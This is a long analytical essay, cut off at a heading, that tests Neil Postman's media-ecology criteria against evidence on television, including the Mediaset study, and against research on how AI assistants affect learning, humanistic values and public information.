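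Italy offers better evidence for Postman's fears. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) is a study of Mediaset, the commercial network that the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built in the early 1980s. About half of Italians could get a good signal in 1985, and nearly all could by 1990. Until 1991 Mediaset's channels carried no news, only soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows, films and sport. Berlusconi entered politics just before the 1994 election. The researchers compared similar towns in the same small area that had stronger or weaker signals in 1985 because of the shape of the hills.

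In 1994 Silvio Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, did almost 1 percentage point better for each standard deviation of extra signal strength. The difference was small, but it came from only a few more years of soap operas and lasted through five elections, until 2008. In 2013 the same towns leaned towards the Five Star Movement, a very different party led by a former comedian. Turnout didn't fall.

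Two age groups account for the effect, for different reasons. People who were 55 or older in 1985 grew attached to the channels and later watched their newscasts, which favoured Berlusconi. This is an effect of biased news and has little to do with Postman's argument. People who were under 10 in 1985 scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy as adults and about a fifth of one lower in literacy, though the literacy result is weaker. They were also 13 points less likely to say that politics interested them. Durante and colleagues think this made them readier to vote for politicians who used simple language and slogans, which fits Postman's argument closely.

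### Was it the medium or the programmes?

But the Italian result contradicts Postman, because the harm came from the junk programmes he thought harmless. Almost every Italian household could already watch the state broadcaster, RAI, which had a public-service mandate and showed mostly news, educational programmes and political discussion. Mediaset therefore brought different programmes to people who already had television. It probably also increased viewing hours, so the programmes may not explain all of the harm.

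In Norway, too, the effects of television appear to have depended on the programmes. State television seems to have encouraged people to take part in politics. But *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, 2019) found, as Durante and colleagues report, that children exposed to entertainment television did worse on the army's entrance tests and ended up with less education.

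A defender of Postman could reply that television drifts towards entertainment whenever viewers have a choice, so good programmes only delay the change. This has some merit, since Mediaset had matched RAI's audience by 1987. But the delay lasted decades, because Italian law kept private companies off the air until 1976 and off national networks for some years after that. Postman also weakened this defence in Denver by blaming the businessmen who ran American television, who had wanted only "a vast and unsleeping money machine". If the wish for money turned politics into entertainment, the moving picture wasn't solely responsible, and a broadcaster with other aims might have done less damage.

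### The schoolteacher and the blacksmith

In the same talk, Postman warned that television might end schoolteachers' careers. He compared teachers who welcomed it to a blacksmith at the turn of the twentieth century who praised the car and expected it to help his business. He gave no date, so the forecast can't be strictly disproved, but the evidence so far is against it. American public schools employed roughly 1.1 million teachers in the mid-1950s, about 2.8 million when he spoke, and more than 3 million in recent years.

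Postman tied the fate of schools to print and compared teachers facing television to blacksmiths facing the car. But schools also look after children while their parents work, and make them practise things they would rather not. Cars could do the work of the horses that blacksmiths shod, whereas a television can't notice that a pupil has misunderstood fractions. An AI assistant can at least answer the pupil's question, so the failure of Postman's forecast about television offers teachers only limited comfort.

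Postman also said that television had made it impossible for an overweight person to run for high office. Chris Christie, who talked openly about his weight, later won two terms as governor of New Jersey and ran for president. Postman exaggerated how far television would change politics, but he was better at predicting the direction of the change. Within ten years of his book, Italians had elected a television magnate, and in 2016 Americans elected a former reality-show host.

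### What a critic could have known early

Some of television's effects were visible almost at once. In 1950 and 1951 a researcher named Maccoby surveyed 622 children in Boston and matched those with television against similar children without it. Gentzkow and Shapiro report that the children with television read less, did less homework and went to bed almost half an hour later. A critic could also have compared the length of the newscasts with the number of House races and guessed that voters would hear little about their local candidates.

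But nobody in 1951 could have known whether the lost homework mattered. Researchers took more than fifty years to find that the average child lost little or nothing by watching television before starting school. In Italy, researchers could not measure the adult numeracy of Mediaset's youngest viewers until 2012, long after anyone could have changed what those children watched. This difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

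People judging AI assistants now can find out, as Maccoby did for television, what users have stopped doing. They have much less basis for a verdict on assistants in general, since the effects of television differed with the programme, the viewer's age and the activity it replaced. An assistant that a school sets up to give hints may differ from one sold for companionship at least as much as RAI differed from Mediaset.

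Later researchers may also find the effects of assistants harder to measure than economists found those of television, because most assistants reach anyone with an internet connection at about the same time, and mountains don't block access to them. Useful comparisons will probably have to come from schools, employers and countries that adopt or restrict assistants at different dates, and researchers can make them only if someone records those dates. Durante and colleagues could do their work because Mediaset still had a technical report on each of the 1,710 transmitters it was running in 1985.

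## What makes a consequence humanistic

Italians who grew up with Mediaset did worse at numeracy as adults, and fewer of them cared about politics. Nearly everyone would call that a bad result, but Griffin's second question is more specifically whether it is antihumanistic. The four criteria in Postman's keynote come closest to defining that word. Others who want technology to serve human beings mean different things by that, and would judge the same AI assistant differently.

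### The four criteria

Postman phrased each criterion as a question that starts "To what extent". He wanted to know how far a medium, or new media in general,

1. "contribute to the uses and development of rational thought";
2. "contribute to the development of democratic processes";
3. "give greater access to meaningful information";
4. "enhance or diminish our moral sense, our capacity for goodness".

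Postman also related access to meaningful information to rational thought and democracy, presumably because people need something to reason about and voters need to know things. In *Informing Ourselves to Death*, he complained that people had far more information than they could use, and that a lack of information isn't why famine and crime persist. On that view, information is meaningful when it helps people with a problem they really have. An assistant looks good by this standard because it answers its user's question, whereas a newscast reports whatever happened that day.

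The criteria have no units or thresholds, so two people could agree on every fact about an assistant and still disagree about "to what extent" it meets them. The criteria also aren't ranked, which matters when a medium does well on one and badly on another, for example by giving voters much more information about their opponents while leading them to despise those opponents.

### Postman's eighteenth century

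The criteria make more sense alongside *Building a Bridge to the Eighteenth Century*, which Postman had published the year before. He thought his own time should learn from the Enlightenment without trying to copy it. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, he credited the period with two ideas that are in tension: the rationalist belief in progress through science and technology, and the Romantic critique, which looked for progress within the person and distrusted machines. A summary from the Institute for the Future of the Book says he took from the period a "universal rational humanism" that combined openness to different interpretations and distrust of all dogma with a sense of moral progress.

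Both ideas appear in the keynote. The questions about rational thought, democracy and access to information reflect the rationalists' concerns, and the question about our moral sense comes from the doubters. In 1749 the Academy of Dijon offered a prize for an essay on whether the revival of the sciences and arts had purified morals, and Rousseau won it by arguing that it hadn't. Postman's last criterion is close to the Dijon question, with "new media" replacing the sciences and arts.

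Postman's humanism is a view about which human powers are worth developing. He said in the keynote that human nature may stay the same, and that the question is "what part will be released and nurtured". This view also explains his objection to the fax machine, since by Domine's account he thought devices like it constrained inquiry and conversation. A deaf person in 1990 might have judged the fax machine differently, because it made conversation at a distance much easier.

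### What people can do and be

The deaf person's answer fits better with the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed further. They judge a society by what its people are actually able to do and be. Possessions matter only for what a person can do with them, so a bicycle gives mobility to someone who can ride and very little to someone who can't. Sen also distinguished what people do from what they could do. A man who fasts and a man who starves both go without food, but only the man who fasts could choose to eat.

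Sen declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities because he thought each society should settle that by public discussion. Nussbaum listed ten, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with other people, and play. She holds that a decent society must secure a minimum of each, and that plenty of one can't make up for the lack of another.

On this reading, a technology such as a vaccine can be humanistic for reasons that have nothing to do with thinking. The danger is that almost every popular product also qualifies, since it adds something a person can do. Defenders of the approach can reply that they also count what people lose. For example, if a town's only bank branch closes because most customers use an app, a resident without a phone can do less than before.

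Postman would have disagreed with the capability approach about choice. Sen and Nussbaum mostly judge by the opportunities people have, because they don't think a government should tell people how to live. Television greatly widened what a family could do in an evening, but Postman judged it by what the family then did and became. Restraint makes sense for a government, but Postman had less reason to hold back because a critic can't make anyone switch off the television.

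### Humans in control

In 2026 politicians who want AI to serve people have often meant that people should control it. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, in ways nobody fully understands. He proposed four guardrails for an international agreement: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

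On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency as one of five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec* supports publishing such rules on the grounds that people can question unfair treatment by an AI system only if they understand how and why it treats them as it does.

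These statements refer to different people. Burnham meant governments and engineers who can stop a dangerous system, and he wanted elected governments to shape AI's future. OpenAI meant mainly the people who use its models, acting within boundaries it sets. A government could remain firmly in charge while people do whatever their AI assistants tell them. A dictator could also have perfect control over his AI systems, which may be why Burnham's list includes more than control.

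Postman closed his Denver talk with a similar hope, that people would "use technology rather than be used by it". But his main example of a technology that uses people was television, which anyone can switch off. He worried about what happens to people who are in control and keep watching.

### The dignity of the person

The Catholic Church offers a third alternative to Postman's reading. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. The note describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. It also says that people have dignity because God created them in his image, so their dignity doesn't depend on skills or achievements.

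Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching, is about protecting the human person in the time of AI. He dated it 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on industrial workers. Leo XIV does not attack technology, and Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, calls his judgements on its promises and risks "measured". Giraud, in *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism*, connects the letter with older papal traditions.

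Postman was sympathetic to this way of thinking. He gave the Denver talk at a church conference on "The New Technologies and the Human Person". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Looking backward into the new millennium*, he insisted that no one could claim to be educated without appreciating religion's role in shaping culture.

But the Church's idea of dignity doesn't allow for more or less. A viewer whom television has made unable to follow an argument has as much dignity as Lincoln had. A technology can therefore respect people's dignity or offend against it, but it can't increase it. This protects people who could count for less under Postman's criteria. No new medium will make a person with advanced dementia reason better or vote more wisely, but how an assistant in a care home treats them still matters.

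### A patient who does as he is told

Suppose a retired bus driver has high blood pressure and failing kidneys, and the drug doses he needs keep changing. Every morning he gives his readings to an AI assistant, which tells him what to take. Its advice is far better than his own judgment and better than his overworked doctor's. At first he asked for reasons, but now he just obeys. He will probably live several years longer.

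Kant's 1784 essay "What Is Enlightenment?" describes someone much like the bus driver. Kant complained that people stay immature because it is comfortable. They can rely on a book for understanding and on a doctor to decide their diet, so they needn't make any effort. The bus driver also does badly on Postman's criteria. He reasons less than he used to. The advice is meaningful in one way, because it bears directly on his problem, but he receives it as an order. His blood pressure has no effect on democracy and hardly any on his moral sense. None of the four criteria covers his extra years of life, which is a serious gap.

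Postman could reply that the comparison is wrong. If the man always did what his doctor said, he has swapped one authority for another and lost little reasoning. That seems right, and it would greatly weaken the complaint. But he has lost a person he could judge for himself, who would have to answer to a licensing board for a bad mistake.

On the capability reading, the assistant looks good because life and health are on Nussbaum's list. Practical reason is also on the list, so it matters whether the man could take the decision back. If he could still see a doctor or ignore the advice, he resembles the man who fasts. If the local clinic has closed because everyone now asks an assistant, he is more like the man who starves. The verdict can therefore change when the clinic closes, even if his state of mind stays the same.

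Burnham's first guardrail requires that people can tell when the AI is going wrong. The bus driver can't, but a regulator who follows the results of thousands of patients perhaps could, and then humans are in control even though the driver only obeys. The answer under OpenAI's values is less certain. The driver has asked the assistant to decide for him, so faithfulness to his intent favours just telling him the dose, while human agency, as most people would understand the phrase, favours getting him to think about it.

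*Antiqua et nova*, from the Vatican's departments, sets the strictest standard. It says that decisions about treatment must stay with a human person and never pass to AI, and that replacing the relationship between patients and those who care for them could deepen the loneliness of illness. If the assistant explained itself and the man decided with understanding, that might meet the requirement about decisions, but it would do nothing about the loneliness.

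The four readings also lead to different remedies. A follower of Postman would have the assistant explain the dose and check that he understood it. A follower of Sen would keep the clinic open, Burnham would pay for monitoring, and the Church would send a nurse. The explanations are probably the cheapest, but if they bored him so much that he stopped using the assistant, he could lose the years he had gained.

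### Trees, rivers and caterpillars

All of these readings put human beings at the centre, though Nussbaum's list includes living with concern for other species. Stephens (2014), in *Toward a More Substantive Media Ecology*, thinks Postman was wrong to centre human beings. Postman said in the keynote that people live in two environments, a natural one of "air, trees, rivers and caterpillars" and a media environment of language, numbers, images and machinery. For Stephens, this division makes "ecology" only a figure of speech. Heise notes in *Unnatural Ecologies* that media theorists took the metaphor from urban sociology, so it was already some way removed from biology when Postman used it.

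Postman made the same distinction elsewhere. He thought animals could not name things at all, which Stephens calls an overstatement in light of animal psychology. He also contrasted a blink, which follows laws of nature, with a wink, which a person chooses. Stephens replies that anyone who pays attention to their own eyelids will find movements that are a bit of both.

The practical complaint is more serious than the one about eyelids. In 1969 Postman called "a badly polluted semantic environment" the most immediate danger to our survival. A critic who believes that will study how screens affect conversation and neglect how the factories, power stations and rubbish dumps behind them affect rivers. None of the four criteria covers the electricity and water that data centres use to run AI assistants. Stephens also objects on ethical grounds that nobody should automatically treat human beings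 as ends and everything else as means.

Postman didn't live to answer, but he could have given a fairly good reply. Only people can decide to adopt or refuse a technology, so a moral test of technology has to be addressed to people. That doesn't mean only people matter. "Our capacity for goodness" doesn't limit whom the goodness is for, and a medium that made its users indifferent to rivers would fail that criterion. Media ecologists have taken a wide view before. Strate (2004) quotes the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong, who counted the entire universe as the human environment.

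This answers the ethical complaint better than the practical one. A data centre could dry up a river without making anybody a worse person, and Postman's criteria would not cover that harm. He would have to count the river among society's losses and say that a loss can be bad without being antihumanistic.

### Whether the assistant itself counts

If humans aren't the only ones who matter, perhaps an AI system could matter too. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, announced on 8 October 2026 that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. According to *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026), the ban covers only extreme cases and does not apply to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests count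 for their own sake.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer. He later also called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous", saying that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, December 2026).

If Suleyman is right about consciousness, models have no welfare to protect, and his argument about control is a warning against a harmful mistake. If he is wrong, following his argument would mean ignoring real suffering because attending to it would be risky. Someone might accept that in an emergency, but it would need a much stronger defence. His warning is also about what developers teach models, whereas Anthropic's ban is a rule for users. A company could enforce the rule without telling its models that their welfare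 matters, though a model might still learn of the rule from news stories in its training data.

Postman would very likely have sided with Suleyman on the facts. In *Technopoly* he retold a story about the computer scientist John McCarthy, who claimed that even a thermostat has beliefs, namely that the room is too hot, too cold or just right. Postman thought McCarthy had redefined "belief" to cover only what a thing does, not any inner state. He would probably have suspected Anthropic of redefining "cruel" in the same way. The thermostat comparison is less convincing for an assistant that can discuss its own states at length, but fluent talk about pain is weak evidence of pain in a system that learned from human writing.

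Postman could best answer by asking how people are affected by regularly tormenting something that pleads with them in fluent English, which doesn't require knowing whether the models feel anything. Kant reasoned this way about animals. He thought that we owe them no direct duties, but that a man who is cruel to them becomes hard towards other people. Postman could therefore support Anthropic's ban under the criterion about our moral sense while agreeing with Suleyman about the models themselves.

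But this makes the ban depend on a claim about users that might be false. Many people kill characters in video games every night and remain kind. If AI systems turned out to have interests, Postman's criteria would also leave out most of what matters to them, because that would happen in training, where no user sees it.

### Why the four criteria are the working test

The four criteria are still more useful than their rivals for examining what AI assistants do to people. They are Postman's own, so the results bear on his way of judging rather than somebody else's. They also describe changes in people that researchers can look for, such as whether pupils reason better after months with an assistant or whether voters know more.

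The alternatives are harder to use for this purpose. The capability approach covers health, income and nearly everything else a person could gain, so applying it is almost the same as asking whether society gains more than it loses. Control is a property of the arrangements around a system, and a company can have excellent arrangements while its users lose the ability to write. Dignity in the Church's sense stays the same whatever an assistant does to its users, so no study could find a change in it.

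The evidence on assistants falls into three groups. Studies of thinking and learning bear on rational thought. Studies of public information bear on democratic processes and access to meaningful information, two criteria that are hard to separate in practice. Studies of moral judgement and relationships bear on our capacity for goodness. The bus driver's extra years fit none of these groups, but they must still count in the answer to Griffin's third question.

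## Effects of AI assistants on thinking and learning

The first of Postman's four criteria concerns both the "uses" and the "development" of rational thought, and an AI assistant can improve one while harming the other. A student might hand in a better-argued essay with an assistant's help but become less able to argue. Most researchers have therefore studied development, usually by testing what people can do once they no longer have the assistant.

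### Offloading

Cognitive offloading means using a tool or other aid to reduce the mental work of a task. Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) gives using a calculator and counting on one's fingers as examples. Offloading is often sensible because it frees people to concentrate on the parts of a job that matter more. The Stanford researchers in the article think that AI differs from earlier tools because it can take over the whole job. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do, whereas a pupil with an AI assistant can paste in the entire question.

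Because of offloading, studies need to measure performance with the tool separately from ability without it. In a research review at Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) summarise a trial by Barcaui in which 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation. Those with ChatGPT took 3.2 hours on average, and the others took 5.8. In a surprise test 45 days later, the students who had not used ChatGPT understood the subject better. Someone who only needed the presentation would still prefer to save the 2.6 hours.

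### How much good evidence there is

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review published in November 2026, covers research relevant to schools. By the end of June the reviewers had collected 1,686 papers, and only 52 met their standard for testing cause and effect. Of the 868 papers considered for the latest update, 201 were randomised trials or close substitutes, and 32 met the standard. The reviewers used an AI model for the first round of screening and acknowledge that it may have excluded some good studies. Most of the new trials took place in universities, and nobody has yet shown that learning gains from AI last much beyond a week.

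Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education favour it, but that an audit of 14 of them found serious flaws. Patrick O'Neill, the community college professor who did the audit, found impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. Some comparisons were heavily skewed in AI's favour. In one study, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions.

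David Deming, a Harvard economist, began 2026 as a sceptic and then read 75 studies, mostly randomised trials. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) counts 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. He worried that researchers might have left disappointing results unpublished, so he looked separately at the 14 studies he knew researchers had registered in advance. Nine were positive, almost the same proportion. This is only partly reassuring, because his list would not include studies that were registered but never written up. The count also combines very different products, so it matters more why some trials found gains and others found losses.

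### One model, two tutors

The clearest comparison comes from a field experiment at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani et al., 2024). Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, covering about 15% of the curriculum. Some practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time. Others practised with GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but used guidance from teachers and withheld answers. A third group practised without AI.

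GPT Base improved performance in practice by 48%, and GPT Tutor improved it by 127%. In a later exam with no assistant, pupils who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most of that loss but didn't produce a gain, so the higher practice marks did not mean that pupils had learned more.

GPT-4 is an old model that made many mistakes, so a more accurate assistant might do less harm. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with GPT-5 in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They gave the assistant the solution to every problem in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the correct answer.

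In the first experiment, 354 American adults worked through 15 fraction problems online. About half had the assistant for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone from the start solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the assistant helped some weak participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment, with 667 people, instead based exclusions on an initial test of easy fractions, taken without the assistant. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, and the remaining difference in skipping could have been chance. In a third experiment, 201 people answered questions on reading passages instead of fractions. Those who lost the assistant got 76% right, against 89% for those who had worked alone,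 and there was a clear difference in skipping too.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with an assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that asking for answers is harmful or that asking for hints is harmless. Those who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89%, far more than the group without AI, although both groups worked unaided. The people who ignored it were therefore probably more motivated or able from the start. The answer-seekers may have been less motivated or able from the start, which could explain part of their poor result.

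The experiments also took only about 15 minutes, and participants earned $3.40 whether or not their answers were right. They had little reason to struggle with fractions that an AI had just been solving for them in seconds. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours, let alone years.

### Learning on the job

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 working programmers, most with at least seven years' experience. The programmers completed two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

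Programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap is about 0.74 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average programmer without AI would beat about three-quarters of those who had it. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either (23 minutes against 25), partly because some people spent many minutes writing their questions. The groups differed most in debugging, which means finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think that is how they learned.

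They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with the assistant into six patterns of use:

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
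| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups were tiny, and the one with the best score had only two people. It's still striking that the programmers who asked only about concepts finished almost as fast as those who delegated everything. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could, so the experiment resembles a job with a deadline more than a course. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result, although the model it tested was a competitor's.

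Those programmers were learning something new, but AI may also affect skills that people already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help detect growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, describes the same fall as roughly 20%, measured against the starting rate.

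This was an observational study, so something else that changed at the centres may explain the fall, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The software also does one narrow job and doesn't hold a conversation, so the findings apply to AI assistants only by analogy. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal". It is therefore still unclear whether experienced doctors lose this skill.

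Offloading work to an AI assistant sometimes affects people other than the user. In a trial by Sungu and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues summarise, 193 Turkish teachers either got a GPT-4o chatbot for a semester or carried on as usual. Those with the chatbot mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they changed little. Nobody told the 2,816 pupils about the chatbot, but those whose teachers had it became less motivated and less confident. Exam scores didn't change on average, but fell among pupils of the weaker teachers.

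### Trials in which pupils learned more

Other trials found gains. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme in Edo State, Nigeria, that offered first-year senior secondary pupils after-school English sessions using Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4. After six weeks, the pupils scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the comparison group, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. The gain was 0.31 on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. Vota (2025), in *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria*, gives the number of pupils as 800.

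"Proven" in that headline is too strong. The sessions added hours of English to the pupils' week, so some of the gain may have come from the extra practice. The trial shows that the programme worked, which is what a ministry of education needs to know, but not how much the chatbot contributed.

A 2026 trial in Sierra Leone avoids part of this problem because it took place within ordinary lessons. For eight weeks, teachers of 1,423 mathematics pupils used the Guided Learning mode of Google's Gemini in half of their lessons. The pupils worked in pairs towards objectives that the teacher had set, and discussed the work as a class. According to Walker and colleagues, pupils in the Gemini group gained 0.258 standard deviations more than pupils who had standard lessons. Pupils who were already better at mathematics gained more. Google makes Gemini and helped to run the trial, so an independent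 replication would be useful.

Students have also learned more with AI that had no special tutoring mode. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates learn an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay about it, using either generative AI or traditional sources. The students with AI knew more about the subject immediately afterward and a week later. Those who mostly asked it for explanations kept more of their gains than those who mostly had it draft essays.

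Two smaller studies in the review come closer to rational thought as Postman meant it than the work on fractions and facts does, but their results conflict. In 2024, Stadler and colleagues reported that German students who researched a scientific question with ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, found the work easier than those who used Google but argued their recommendations less well. In 2025, Kao and colleagues tested ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asks students Socratic questions, in a study of only 90 Taiwanese 10th-graders. Those who used it scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than both those who got feedback from one another and those who got no help.

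In the largest trial of a tutoring tool in the review, Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform that 6,997 American pupils were using. The tutor slowed their practice and didn't improve their learning overall.

These studies suggest that people are more likely to learn from an assistant when they set out to learn something than when they mainly want to finish a task. That fits the programmers racing to finish, the Brazilians preparing their presentation, and the undergraduates who wanted explanations. But the studies differ in many other ways, and no trial has tested this pattern directly.

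### The calculator objection

Someone could accept all the losses in these trials and still not be worried. Calculators displaced long division and writing displaced feats of memory, yet hardly anybody wants those skills back. On this view, testing people without AI is like testing an accountant without a spreadsheet. If the assistant will always be available, what matters is how well people do with it, and those results are usually good.

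One reply is that people need some skills in order to learn others. Liu and colleagues concede that people can delegate fractions to a calculator, but argue that a child who never masters fractions can't go on to algebra, and that critical reasoning depends on reading in the same way. This is a good reason to worry about children and beginners, but a much weaker reason to worry about an adult who learned fractions thirty years ago and has let the skill lapse.

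The other reply is that somebody has to check the tool's answers. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* makes this point in connection with the Turkish pupils, noting that AI models often state false things, so people need enough expertise to judge what they are told. Shen and Tamkin's result makes the problem worse, because the skill that suffered most was debugging, which programmers need to catch an assistant's errors. Calculators pose less of a problem because they almost never get a sum wrong, and a user with a rough idea of the answer will notice a slipped decimal point.

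People need to check assistants' answers less as the assistants improve, and less still when something other than a person can do the checking, as when a programmer runs automatic tests on new code. But an assistant can answer the wrong question flawlessly. Suppose a couple asks one to compare two mortgages and it does so perfectly, when they would have been better off renting. They will notice only if they can follow the reasoning well enough to see that it assumes they should buy.

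The fact that nobody misses a skill is also weak evidence that losing it was harmless, since people who have lost a standard no longer judge by it. This argument has limits, because it could make the loss of any forgotten craft look like a hidden harm. The calculator objection seems right about particular skills but wrong about the general ability to follow and test an argument, because people need that ability to decide which skills they can safely lose. The trials mostly measure particular skills, and nobody knows how many of those a person can hand over to an assistant before the general ability suffers.

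### The technology or its design

The Turkish experiment is the best evidence on which losses are structural and which are contingent, in Qadri and colleagues' terms. The 17% loss came from a design that let pupils skip the practice. It can't be a necessary result of practising mathematics with GPT-4, because GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same model.

Withholding answers does not always help students learn. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5, and those who got the correct answer with an explanation straight away did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. In a German trial, Fütterer and colleagues found no benefit from adding prompts about learning strategies to an ordinary chatbot. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may matter more than its style, since GPT Tutor had guidance from teachers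 and the other two tools didn't. Human involvement may matter as well. Langreo (2026), in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, reports that a key factor in AI-assisted tutoring is how much a human tutor takes part.

The temptation to let an assistant do the work does seem structural. An assistant general enough to explain any piece of homework can also do it, and its maker can't remove the ability to do homework without losing much of the ability to explain it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after explicit warnings, about 25% still did.

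A study of ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, suggests that some students use chatbots to do their unsupervised practice. Students can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot, but not a problem based on a graph, so Rismanchian and colleagues used the graph problems as a comparison. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on word problems when they practised unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of getting word problems right fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. A student who used to get 75% right would drop to about 69%. Rismanchian told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

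How far people give in to the temptation depends on the setting in which they use the assistant. Deming describes a course at Brown University that banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. After the professor announced that the final would be supervised and in person, many students dropped the course, and the average on the final was 49%. The exams may have differed in difficulty, but that is unlikely to explain a 47-point gap. Better exam rules can change what students do in the exam hall, but schools have less control over homework. Even if a school buys a carefully designed tutor, pupils can open an ordinary chatbot in another window.

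## Effects on public information and democratic debate

Some voters use chatbots to work through their ballots, much as some students use them to finish homework. One such voter, a man named Hain, told the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had neither the time nor the desire to do the research he used to do. He liked the chatbot so much that he posted a video urging other voters to try it. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a June survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024.

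Hain may have cast a better-informed vote than he would have alone, which would meet Postman's third criterion, access to meaningful information. Postman's second criterion, the effect on democratic processes, also depends on where the answers came from and whether anyone else could check them.

### From an index to an answer

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether a bond measure on her ballot would raise her rent. A search engine gives her a list of links, and before she reads anything, she can see that one goes to the county assessor, one to a landlords' association and one to the local paper. She chooses what to read, and can discount what the landlords say.

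An assistant without web access generates its answer from a trained model instead of looking anything up. Its developer trained the model on an enormous amount of text, split into fragments of words, and the model learned which fragments tend to follow which. When the tenant types her question, the model calculates a probable next fragment, adds it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The assessor's page and the landlords' leaflet may both have influenced the probabilities, but she can't tell how much either one influenced any given sentence. Qadri and colleagues describe the index as pointing readers to sources they will go on to consult, and the model as generating text that relies on sources they will never see.

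Besides losing the origin of each claim, the tenant no longer comes across neighbouring articles she wasn't looking for. A claim from a peer-reviewed paper and the same claim from a chat forum can reach her in identical prose. She also may not learn that the sources disagreed, because the model blends them into what Qadri and colleagues call an "appearance of consensus". This last loss probably matters most for a democracy, since people vote on a measure because they disagree about it.

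Qadri and colleagues contrast the model with an encyclopedia in which scholars sign their entries and readers can challenge them. This slightly idealizes the past, since most voters never consulted a signed encyclopedia entry about a bond measure. A neighbour who "read somewhere" that rents would go up has also blended his sources, but he misinforms only one street, where people know him well enough to judge how far to trust him.

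### What citations repair

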